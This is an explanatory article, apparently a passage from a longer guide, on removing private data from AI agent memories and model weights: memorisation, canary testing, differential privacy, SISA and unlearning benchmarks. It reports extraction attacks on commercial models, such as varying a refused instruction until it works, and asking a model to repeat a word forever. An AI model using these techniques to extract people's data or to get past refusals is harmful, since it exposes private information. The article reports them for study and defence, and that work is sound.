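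Writing each memory from a small context can reduce the loss. The researchers had the same model extract facts from four messages at a time, without showing it any earlier memories. Forgetting 1% of messages then erased 3.8% of memories. Even before any deletion, the agent also answered questions better, scoring 31.8 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 27.8 when it summarised whole sessions. Small contexts make lineage more important, because the model copied 68 of the 71 secrets exactly, up from 60. They also don't suit every kind of memory, since a profile that combines months of conversation has to draw on many messages.

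The other way is to rewrite the lost memories from the surviving messages. With whole-session summaries, forgetting 1% of messages cut the score from 27.8 to 13.8 on questions whose answers were still in those surviving messages. Summarising the 169 affected sessions again took 19 minutes on one graphics processor and restored the score to 27.9. With four-message contexts, the model had to redo only 57 short extracts. An operator can combine the two methods, but rewriting works only if the original messages still exist.

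Existing software may need changes before either method is practical. By default, mem0 shows its model the last ten messages, so one message becomes a parent of many later memories. When the researchers added Linera to mem0 and used it to forget two of six messages, only one of 11 memories survived. Their experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and larger models may copy secrets more or less often.

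### What lineage does not reach

If the provider has trained a model on Alice's conversation, the door code may also be in the model's weights, and deleting her stored memories will not remove it from there.

Deleting by lineage also misses repeated mentions and indirect evidence, because it removes only one message and whatever was derived from it. If Alice mentioned the code again a month later, forgetting the first message leaves the second and everything derived from it readable. The first strategy in Zhang and colleagues' test removed the message that stated the secret and everything derived from it, yet the remaining evidence still revealed 85% to 99% of the secrets. Before deleting anything, an agent could search for other messages on the same subject and ask the user whether to remove them too.

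An agent with tools can also relearn a fact it has deleted by looking it up. Alice's assistant, for example, might find the code in an email from her landlord. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from removing the fact from memory and weights.

Finally, deletion can't remove copies that have already left the system. The agent may have sent the code to a cleaner, or an intruder may have copied the memory the day before. Alice can still protect her flat by changing the door code, which makes every copy of the old one useless.

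## Keeping secrets out of training and finding those that got in

A door code or an API key is much harder to remove from a model's weights than to leave out of the training data.

### How models memorise training text

A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. A token here is a word or part of a word, not an access token. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Most text follows patterns, such as grammar, that also help the model predict other text. No pattern predicts the digits of somebody's phone number, so the model can get better at predicting them only by storing them.

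In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to 5 MB of financial news and trained a small model on the result. When they typed the sentence as far as "078-", the model completed the number. In related tests, a model began memorising a random number after one pass through the data, and memorisation peaked when the model was best at predicting new text, so excessive training wasn't the cause.

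Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured what makes memorisation more likely. They used GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, because its training text is public. They gave each model the start of a training passage and counted the passage as extractable if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Three things raised the share of extractable passages:

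- Model size. A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages.
- Repetition. The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, but the share rose steadily for passages with up to 900 copies.
- Prompt length. The largest model completed 33% of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450.

These percentages are high because the researchers chose many repeated passages. To check that the larger models weren't just better at guessing, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had different training data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

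A given number of repetitions should matter less in a larger dataset. *Hubble* (2025) calls this dilution and studies it by training matching models on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens.

### What researchers have extracted

An early study recovered addresses and phone numbers from GPT-2, but identified only about 600 memorised passages in 40 GB of training text. Later, researchers extracted training text from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever.

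Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly, then kept asking for more. If a model refused, they tried random variations of the instruction, with changed letters or shuffled words, until one worked. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are their results for the first Harry Potter book:

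| Model | Variations tried | Share of the book extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The table's rows can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run with its own settings. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which limited its output but doesn't show how much its weights hold. Most of the experiments, which covered 13 books, extracted 10% or less. Famous books exist in many copies online, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model would reveal a phone number that appears in one email. They do show that the safeguards on commercial models didn't reliably prevent extraction.

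A match can also be a lucky guess, especially if it is short. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from articles written later. It correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages. Based on the later articles, the rate of correct guesses was about 1.84%, so guessing could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. An auditor who reports short matches should therefore run the same test on similar text that the model can't have memorised.

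Memorised text may also be too unlikely to appear in practice. If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, then

chance of seeing it within n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of extracting a passage word for word within 100,000 attempts, the chance of success on each attempt, p, must be at least about 0.00003. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book met this standard. The 12.3% figure is more useful for estimating what an outsider could obtain by prompting the model, and the 68.5% figure for judging what the weights contain.

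### Live credentials in Common Crawl

Many developers train models on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, describes how Truffle Security searched for credentials in the archive's December 2024 edition, which contains 400 TB of data from 2.67 billion pages. The company ran its scanner, TruffleHog, on 20 servers and counted a credential as live only if the service it belonged to accepted it.

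The scan found 11,908 live credentials on 2.76 million pages, or about one in every thousand pages scanned. About 63% of the credentials appeared on more than one page. One key for WalkScore, a service that rates how walkable an address is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Repetition makes a model more likely to memorise a credential, although the number of copies that reach the model depends on how its developer prepares the data.

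Despite the title, the search doesn't show that any model, including DeepSeek's, memorised a key. Truffle Security had no access to DeepSeek's training data and didn't try to extract the keys from a model. It also scanned raw web responses, including the code behind each page. A developer who keeps only the readable text would discard many of these keys before training.

Anyone can download Common Crawl and search it for keys, which is easier than extracting them from a model. These keys were therefore exposed as soon as they appeared on public web pages, before any model trained on them. Truffle Security worked with the companies that had issued the largest numbers of these keys, rather than trying to contact some 12,000 website owners, and the companies revoked or replaced several thousand.

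### Measuring memorisation with planted secrets

A developer can find out how readily a training process memorises secrets by planting some invented ones, which researchers call canaries. The method in Carlini and colleagues' 2018 study works like this for a six-digit code:

1. Choose a sentence with a gap, such as "The access code is ______".
2. Fill the gap with a random code and add the sentence to the training data. Add other codes in the same way, some once and some many times.
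3. Train the model with the settings intended for the real one.
4. Fill the gap with every possible code and calculate how likely the model is to produce each version.
5. Rank the codes from most to least likely and find the rank of the planted one.

The result is a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true one)

This exposure measures memorisation in bits. It isn't a length of time and has no connection with the exposure window.

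There are 1,000,000 six-digit codes, and log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9. If the planted code has rank 1, its exposure is 19.9 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000, the exposure is 19.9 − 10.0, or about 10 bits. At rank 500,000, the average expected by chance, it is 1 bit.

An attacker who guesses codes in the order the model ranks them needs as many guesses as the right code's rank, compared with about 500,000 on average without the model. A rank of 1,000 therefore matters little if the code opens an account that locks after five wrong attempts, but a lot if the attacker can test guesses freely.

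The maximum depends on the number of candidates, so scores for different kinds of secret aren't directly comparable. In the same study, the researchers trained models on emails from the energy company Enron, which contained real card and social security numbers. They extracted three of the ten secrets they examined. One was a social security number with an estimated exposure of 32, while a card number with an exposure of 36 resisted extraction. Card numbers are longer, and their maximum is about 53 bits, compared with 30 for a nine-digit social security number. (An estimate can slightly exceed the maximum because it comes from a fitted curve, which avoids scoring every candidate.)

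The researchers also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on the messages of millions of users. Even a phrase planted 10,000 times in the huge training set reached an exposure of only 10, too low for their extraction method to recover it.

A low score can mislead if the planted secrets don't resemble the real ones. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model at OpenAI to answer bank customers' questions. They planted four-digit reference numbers, for which the maximum exposure is 13.3, in the replies the model had to learn. When the customer's message also contained the number, median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances, because the model had learned to copy the number from the message. When they blanked out the number in the message but left it in the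 reply, exposure reached the maximum within 16 appearances.

Exposure also depended on when a secret appeared in training. With a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), secrets that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.7 if they appeared early and 13.3 if they appeared late. When the learning rate fell during training, early secrets had higher exposure than late ones. Planting other secrets more often also raised the exposure of secrets that appeared four times, from 3.4 to the maximum.

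A company that fine-tunes a model on support chats should therefore plant secrets in the same places where real ones appear in its data. If its staff look up account numbers and type them into replies, the planted numbers should appear only in replies. Schwarzschild and colleagues also recommend varying the timing and the mix of planted secrets before concluding that the risk is low.

### Scanning, deduplication and differential privacy

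Secret scanning should come first, because it can remove a credential before training starts. A scanner looks for known formats and can replace each match with a placeholder. Truffle Security's search shows that scanning is feasible even for 400 TB of data, but scanners miss secrets that are mistyped or in unfamiliar formats. They also can't query a service to check whether a sentence about someone's illness is true.

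Carlini and colleagues tried to find secrets without relying on their format. They trained two models on separate parts of the data and removed sentences that were much more predictable to one model than to the other. This method missed some secrets, and it can't find a secret that appears in both parts.

Incomplete masking may make memorisation worse. In the bank experiment, the model memorised far more when a number was missing from the message but still in the reply. A scanner that catches "ref: 2893" in a customer's message but misses "your reference is 2893" in the answer would create the same situation. Once the scanner has found a secret, the company should remove every occurrence of it.

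The next step is to remove duplicates. Since repetition increases memorisation, this lowers the risk even for secrets the scanner missed. The main drawback is that finding repeated passages in a large dataset takes a lot of computation. Deduplication also can't guarantee that a secret won't be memorised, because models memorise some passages that have only a few copies. It works poorly when the same secret appears in different surroundings. For example, removing duplicate pages would leave the WalkScore key on every page whose other text was different.

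Differential privacy is the only one of the three measures with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let A be the training procedure. Then for any set S of possible models,

P( A(D) is in S ) ≤ e^ε × P( A(D′) is in S ) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1, adding someone's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. The model is therefore similar to one trained without the record, which is what approximate unlearning tries to achieve after training.

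To achieve this, the training software limits how much each example can change the weights, then adds random noise to hide its remaining influence. Carlini and colleagues planted a nine-digit number in the training data and trained the same small model with different amounts of noise. In the table, a higher loss means worse predictions on new text.

| Training | ε | Loss | Exposure of the planted number |
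|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No guarantee | 1.17 | 31.0 (extractable) |
| Very little noise | 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| More noise | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Most noise | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

The strongest differential privacy protection raised the loss by 44%, and training was 10 to 100 times slower than usual. Adding a tiny amount of noise stopped the extraction and raised the loss by only 8%, but the resulting ε of one billion gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, so a better attack might still succeed. These figures come from a small model and early software, and may be quite different for a large model today.

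The guarantee also weakens when a secret appears in several records. For k copies, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), so ten copies with ε = 1 give a factor of about 22,000. Differential privacy therefore works best after scanning and deduplication. A company can also treat everything one user wrote as a single record, which protects details that the user repeated but requires more noise.

### Revoke first, then investigate

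If a live credential turns up in training data, its owner should revoke it at once, because a revoked credential no longer works even if the model has memorised it. Testing for memorisation first would leave the credential working for longer, and even if the test didn't extract it, another prompt might.

Some personal data can be similarly replaced, as when a bank cancels a payment card and issues a new number. But nobody can cancel a medical record or a home address, and both are difficult to remove from a trained model's weights. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, recovered up to 97% of the invented postcodes that unlearning had supposedly removed from one model.

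Scanners work best on credentials, which have recognisable formats, and a missed credential can still be revoked. They are much less reliable for medical notes and other personal details in ordinary prose, which can't be revoked if missed. A developer who can apply differential privacy to only part of the training data should therefore use it for people's private messages and records before public code.

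## Removing training data from a model

A personal record stored in a model's weights stays there until the developer changes the weights or replaces the model. Exact removal methods produce a model that could just as well have come from training without the record, but they take a lot of computation, and some must be set up before the first training run. Approximate methods adjust the existing model and are much faster, but they usually don't guarantee how close the result is to a model retrained without the record.

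### Full retraining

The simplest exact method is to remove the forget set from the training data and retrain from new random weights. A developer can't just subtract a record's contribution. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains that each update starts from weights shaped by all earlier updates, so leaving out one record would have changed every later step.

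Retraining requires the whole retain set and the original training software. The developer must first find every copy of the record, since the new model can learn it from a duplicate. Until the new model is ready, the old one either goes offline or continues to expose the record. If training takes 60 days and the company keeps the old model in service, the record stays exposed for another 60 days even if retraining starts the moment a request arrives.

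How much retraining is needed to remove a record depends on which stage of training used it. If the record was only in a small fine-tuning set, the developer can return to the model as it was before fine-tuning and repeat only that stage without the record, which may take hours. If it was in the pretraining data, the developer has to retrain the model from the beginning.

### Retraining one shard

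Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the cost by limiting which weights any record can affect. Their method is called SISA, for Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training:

1. Divide the training data at random into shards, with each record in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without passing any information between the models.
3. Within each shard, add the data in slices, and save a checkpoint before each new slice.
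4. To make a prediction, run all the models and take a majority vote, or average their predictions.
5. To remove a record, go back to the last checkpoint from before its slice and retrain that one model from there without the record.

With 20 shards, one deletion request affects one model and 5% of the data. Dividing each shard into slices makes retraining faster still, though on average at most 1.5 times as fast. Suppose a shard has 50 slices and the record is in slice 30. The developer trained the model first on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2, and so on, so later steps used more data. Repeating steps 30 to 50 therefore takes 66% of the computation used to train the shard's model originally. The developer also has to delete the checkpoints saved from step 30 onward, because the record influenced them.

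Several requests may fall in the same shard, so handling them together saves computation. If K requests are spread at random over S shards, the expected share of the data to retrain is about

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

For a batch of 20 requests and 20 shards, the expected share of shards to retrain is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, which is about 13 shards. Handling the requests one at a time would take 20 shard retrainings, as much computation as retraining all 20 models.

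Handling requests in batches saves retraining but leaves records in the system longer. Suppose one request arrives each day and retraining a shard takes a day. If the company retrains after each request, it removes every record within a day. If it waits for 20 requests, it saves about seven shard retrainings, but the first record waits an extra 19 days and the average record 9.5. The company can avoid this delay by taking the affected model out of the vote as soon as a request arrives and retraining it later, since no other model has learned from the record. This works for a few requests, but after 20 it would leave only about seven models voting.

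Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. On a dataset of shopping records, it handled eight deletion requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. On photographs of house numbers, it handled 18 requests 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of images whose correct label was among the top five predictions fell by 19 percentage points. Each ImageNet model was trained on only about 64 examples per category.

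The researchers reduced the loss of accuracy by starting from a model already trained on ImageNet and using SISA only to adapt it to a smaller image dataset. With ten shards, top-five accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The guarantee of exact removal covers only the data used for the adaptation, so removing a record from the original training data would still require full retraining.

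Sharding stops helping when a batch contains more than about three requests per shard. With 60 requests and 20 shards, the formula gives an expected 95% of shards needing retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues expect real requests to be rare, citing an estimate of around one per million training records. But the limit depends on the number of requests, however large the dataset is. At one per million, a dataset of a billion records would produce 1,000 requests, enough to affect all 20 shards many times over. More shards would restore the saving, but every prediction would then need more models.

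A developer who knows where removal requests are likely to come from can group the records likely to be affected in the same shards. If most requests come from one country and its records are in two of 20 shards, a large batch of requests may leave the other 18 untouched. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this grouping could make predictions less fair, because people from groups that a model treats badly may be more likely to ask for removal.

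The guarantee also assumes that people don't choose what to remove based on the model's output. They might, for example if a model's answers upset certain users, who then withdraw their data. The remaining records then depend partly on a model trained on the deleted ones. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows how to obtain deletion guarantees in this case too, by drawing each shard independently of the others.

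SISA is hard to apply to large language models. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) considers it rarely practical for modern language models because it needs a special training process and extra storage. Generating text would also require running every shard's model for every word. Recent work still uses SISA for image classifiers, as in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026).

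A more promising use is in fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues describe versions that leave the base model unchanged and train only small added components on separate parts of the data. A company could train one adapter per customer and delete the adapter when the customer leaves. That removes everything the system's weights learned from the customer's data, provided the data was never used for anything else.

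### Certified removal

Certified removal calculates how the weights would have changed without a record, instead of retraining. It works best for simple models whose training loss has the shape of a bowl. (The loss measures how bad a model's predictions are, and training looks for the lowest point.) Taking out one record moves the lowest point, and the method estimates where it has gone:

new weights = w + H⁻¹g

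Here w denotes the current weights, and g is the gradient of the removed record's loss, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. H is the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data and describes how sharply that loss curves.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and learns the average of 2, 4 and 9 by minimizing the sum of ½(w − x)² over the three numbers. Training gives w = 5. To remove the 9, the developer calculates the gradient of the loss on it, g = 5 − 9 = −4. Each remaining number adds 1 to the curvature, so H = 2. The new weight is 5 + (−4)/2 = 3, which is the average of 2 and 4.

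The answer is exact because this loss is quadratic. With most other losses, one step leaves a small error, which the method hides with random noise. This gives a guarantee similar to differential privacy, but the comparison is between the model after removal and a fully retrained one.

For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns, and at two bytes per entry it would fill two million terabytes. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation as intractable for large language models. Approximating H reduces the computation, but the loss of a large network isn't shaped like a simple bowl. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods based on such estimates assume a regularity that deep networks don't strictly have. The certificate is only as reliable as that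 assumption, so for now it is mainly useful for models such as linear regression.

### The forget loss and the retain loss

Most methods for large language models give up the guarantee and fine-tune the existing model on two goals at once. Xu and colleagues write the combined loss in roughly this form:

total loss = λ_f × forget loss + λ_r × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at reproducing the forget set. The retain loss falls as the model gets better on the retain set or stays closer to its original behaviour there. The weights λ_f and λ_r balance the two losses. The model loses useful abilities if λ_f is too high and still reproduces the forget set if λ_r is too high. Methods differ mainly in their forget loss.

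**Gradient ascent** is ordinary training in reverse, so it makes the correct next token less likely. Used alone, it soon ruins the model. When Zhang and colleagues used it to remove 5% of a test dataset, the model's general performance quickly fell to zero and its answers became gibberish.

They trace the collapse to the size of the updates, using a simple classifier as an example. If a model gives the correct token probability p, the update to that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. Updates therefore shrink as the model learns in ordinary training, but grow as it forgets under gradient ascent. When the model is almost sure of a phone number, at p = 0.9, 1 − p is 0.1. Once it has stopped producing the number, at p = 0.01, 1 − p is 0.99, so the update is nearly ten times as large. The loss has no lowest point, so the updates never settle, and they change weights that the model also uses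 for everything else.

Gradient ascent damages a model partly because it also lowers the probability of tokens that were never sensitive. When a developer uses it to remove the address in "The customer lives at 14 Harbour Street", it also makes "lives at" less likely. Qiu and colleagues describe methods that select only the important tokens or give them more weight.

Adding a retain loss, a combination called gradient difference (GradDiff), slows the damage. The two goals can still conflict, since an update that removes the address may also make the model worse at other addresses. As a remedy, Ren and colleagues describe scaling the two gradients to the same length before combining them, so that neither dominates the update.

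**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) weakens the push as the model forgets. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, by keeping only the disfavoured answer. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to an answer in the forget set, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The forget loss, averaged over the set, is

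(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting above zero. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

| Current probability as a share of the original | Weight if β = 0.5 | Weight if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing forgotten yet) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

At the start, NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, the weight on the updates approaches zero. A smaller β delays this, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. A small β can still work for long answers because r is a product over tokens. If each token in a 50-token answer becomes ten times less likely, r falls to 10⁻⁵⁰, and even with β = 0.1 the weight is only 0.00002.

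Zhang and colleagues prove that a model trained with negative preference optimization (NPO) moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than one trained with gradient ascent. With a retain loss added, NPO gave reasonable results when removing half of the test dataset, whereas earlier methods struggled to remove 10%. A later variant, SimNPO, adjusts for answer length and replaces the original model's probability with a fixed threshold.

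**Representation misdirection** (RMU) works inside the model. Its developers designed it for hazardous knowledge, but a developer can also apply it to ordinary training data. It uses activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a text. The loss has two terms, one for each set:

|a(forget text) − c·u|² + |a(retain text) − a₀(retain text)|²

Here a is the current model's activations at a chosen layer, a₀ is the original model's, u is a random list of numbers and c is a scaling factor. The first term pulls the activations for forget texts towards a meaningless target. The second term keeps the activations for other texts close to the original model's.

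Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a forget text produces the activations (3, 1) and the target c·u is (6, 8). The first term is (3 − 6)² + (1 − 8)² = 58, and training reduces it by moving the activations towards (6, 8). The second term starts at zero. If the same updates shift a retain text's activations from (2, 5) to (2, 6), the second term rises to 1 and training starts to move them back towards (2, 5).

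Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression because it redirects the model's processing of a subject without trying to erase what the weights hold. They class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal. Shankar and colleagues doubt that gradient ascent achieves removal, because they conclude that it moves the model in a new direction instead of reversing the original training, and leaves its internal representations largely intact.

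### What each method needs

The approximate methods below all require access to the model's weights, so a company that uses a model only through an API can't apply them itself.

| Method | Text to be removed | Retained data | Copy of the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Only to identify it | All of it | No |
| SISA | Only to identify it | The affected shard | Checkpoint from before the record |
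| Gradient ascent | Yes | No | No |
| GradDiff | Yes | A sample | No |
| NPO | Yes | Usually a sample | Yes |
| SimNPO | Yes | Usually a sample | No |
| RMU | Yes | A sample | Yes |

As the second column shows, NPO needs the text being unlearned, which complicates privacy requests. A developer who deletes a medical letter on the day the patient asks no longer has that text, but keeping the letter for the unlearning run prolongs its exposure. The developer can move the letter to a restricted store, run the unlearning, and then delete both the letter and the original model, which still holds the letter in its weights.

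Many requests also don't come with a forget set. A person may ask a company to remove everything about her without listing any documents. Qiu and colleagues say that developers usually turn such a request into a set of texts about the subject. Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient set may leave out some of the records from which the model learned the information. NPO could then work perfectly on the chosen texts but leave the same facts available through other wording.

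### TOFU and MUSE

Researchers need a retrained model to measure how close an approximate method comes to retraining. TOFU makes this practical by using 200 invented authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Researchers fine-tune one model on all 200 authors, then use an unlearning method to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They fine-tune a second model without the authors to be removed. Because these authors don't exist, the second model can't have learned about them from its earlier training data.

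One of TOFU's tests measures how strongly a model prefers a correct answer to a similar wrong one, then compares the pattern of these preferences in the unlearned and retrained models. A model that simply refuses to answer may fail this test, because it may decline to name an author's birthplace but still assign the right city a high probability.

MUSE tests whether a model still reproduces passages from real news articles and books word for word, and whether it can answer questions about them. It also applies membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out from the model's confidence whether a text was in the training data. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, for instance if it no longer quotes a chapter but can still paraphrase it.

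Both benchmarks fine-tune a model on the material shortly before testing its removal. A fact that appeared thousands of times in the pretraining data, in many different documents, may be much harder to remove, so a good score on TOFU is weak evidence that a method can remove a famous book.

### How rankings change with the metric

Published results are hard to compare because researchers use different models, settings and scores. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods under matched conditions, using the TOFU benchmark and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Each method had 27 attempts to find good settings.

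Dorna and colleagues scored each method from 0 to 1 on forgetting, privacy and utility. A higher forgetting score means less of the material remains. Privacy measures how closely the model matches a retrained one under four membership inference attacks. Utility covers general performance and fluent answers. They combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any score is low.

The test also included two methods that train the model to reply that it doesn't know. IdkNLL only rewards that reply, while IdkDPO also penalises the original answer. AltPO trains the model to give invented but plausible answers in place of the original, and UNDIAL trains it on its own predictions after lowering the score of the token to be forgotten.

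| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three combined | Combined without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | about 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
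| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Without the privacy score, GradDiff moves from last place to first. By the same formula, the retrained model would score about 0.47 (the published table repeats its three-part score of 0.58), below six of the eight methods. Since the retrained model is the correct result, this ranking rewards excessive removal. GradDiff makes the forgotten answers far less likely than they would be in a model that had never seen them, and an attacker can use that unusual gap to identify which texts the developer removed.

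By contrast, IdkNLL trains the model to answer "I don't know", but its forgetting score of 0.08 means that the model still retains nearly all the material.

NPO's low privacy score is surprising, since Zhang and colleagues had found that it came closer to retraining than earlier methods. The choice of settings may explain some of the difference. Dorna and colleagues chose settings by forgetting and utility alone, because a real developer would have no retrained model to compare with. This favours settings that remove too much. They acknowledge that the choice of settings can change the rankings considerably, and they compared methods on only one small model and one benchmark. SimNPO is a sensible first method to try on similar data, but these results don't show that it is best for a large commercial model.

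Dorna and colleagues also tested the metrics, using 30 models trained with the TOFU facts and 30 trained without them. A common score based on word overlap separated the two groups only moderately well, at 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An answer can score well on it by repeating the question's wording while getting the fact wrong. Extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest, reached 0.92. It was also the most reliable metric overall once they included tests of whether the material could come back.

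In a 2026 survey, Shankar and colleagues find that none of the method families they reviewed produces a model that matches one retrained without the forget set, the data to be removed. In another survey from that year, Xu and colleagues find that reported results depend on how researchers build the forget set, what retained data they use and which recovery tests they run.

### Repeated requests

Benchmarks usually test a single removal request, but a company may receive requests every week. Exact methods handle repeated requests predictably. Each SISA retraining restores the guarantee, although the shards shrink and accuracy slowly falls. Ren et al. and Shankar et al. both list repeated requests as an unsolved problem for approximate methods.

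Repeated removal runs can cause drift, because small errors accumulate when each run starts from the result of the last. If every run preserved 99% of the model's score on useful tasks, the score after 50 runs would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61% of the original, even though no single run did noticeable damage. A developer should therefore compare each new version's scores with the original model's as well as the previous version's.

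Information removed in an earlier run can also return. If the March run removes one customer's address and the April run targets only another's, April's forget loss does not suppress the first address. The retain loss may even restore it if the retain set still contains the first customer's records.

Including all earlier targets in every run prevents this, but with NPO the result depends on the reference model. If the developer uses March's unlearned model as the reference in April, r and the weight both start at 1 again for the address that March's run removed, so NPO trains at full strength against text the model has already forgotten. Keeping the original model as the reference avoids this, because r stays low. But the developer then has to keep a model that holds every record it has promised to remove, along with the records themselves.

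The best way to limit these problems is to treat approximate unlearning as a temporary measure between scheduled retrainings. Each retraining leaves out every record that people have asked to have removed so far, which ends the drift and lets the company delete the old reference model. The inventory should give the dates of both the unlearning and the retraining, since only retraining removes a record exactly.

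None of the experiments described here involved a developer using approximate unlearning to answer deletion requests on a production model, though a company could be doing so without publishing it. Ren and colleagues describe a service in which users submit requests and the developer releases updated models, but they present it as a scenario and list the obstacles to wider use.

### Choosing a method

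Dorna and colleagues put the turnaround for an approximate run on their one-billion-parameter model at 15 minutes, so 27 attempts would take just under seven hours. Larger models take longer, and the developer also needs time to test whether anyone can recover the removed material. The times below are counted from when the developer has found the relevant records.

| Kind of request | Guarantee wanted | Access available | Method | Time to completion |
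|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record in the pretraining data | Exact | All retained data and the training software | Full retraining | As long as the original training |
| Record used only in fine-tuning | Exact | Model from before fine-tuning, and the remaining data | Repeat the fine-tuning | As long as the fine-tuning, often hours or days |
| Record in a system built with shards | Exact | Shards and earlier checkpoints | SISA | Up to one shard's training time, plus any wait for a batch |
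| Record in a simple model such as linear regression | Within a stated distance of retraining | Weights, the record and the curvature of the loss | Certified removal | One calculated update |
| Known texts in a trained language model | Test results only | Weights, forget set and retain set | SimNPO, or NPO with a reference model | Hours or days, including tests |
| A subject with no complete list of sources | Lower test scores, possibly through suppression | Weights, sample texts and the original model | RMU | Hours or days, including tests |
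| Text in another company's hosted model | Suppression until the provider acts | Prompts and replies only | Output filter, and a request to the provider | Filter within a day, removal unknown |

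## Leaving out or isolating dangerous capabilities

Nobody can list a complete forget set for a dangerous capability, partly because models learn from small amounts of data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that researchers could get some basic French out of GPT-2, even though its training data was English text with an occasional French phrase.

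Dangerous capabilities also overlap with useful ones. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of vaccine manufacturing, which requires some of the same knowledge as developing biological weapons. The paper adds that if the overlap is large enough, no method may be able to separate the two cleanly.

Capabilities suppressed after training, with methods such as RMU, often return after a little more training. Developers can act earlier, by leaving the dangerous subject out of the training data or by controlling which weights learn it. They can also leave the model intact and restrict who can use it and for what.

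### WMDP, a stand-in for hazardous knowledge

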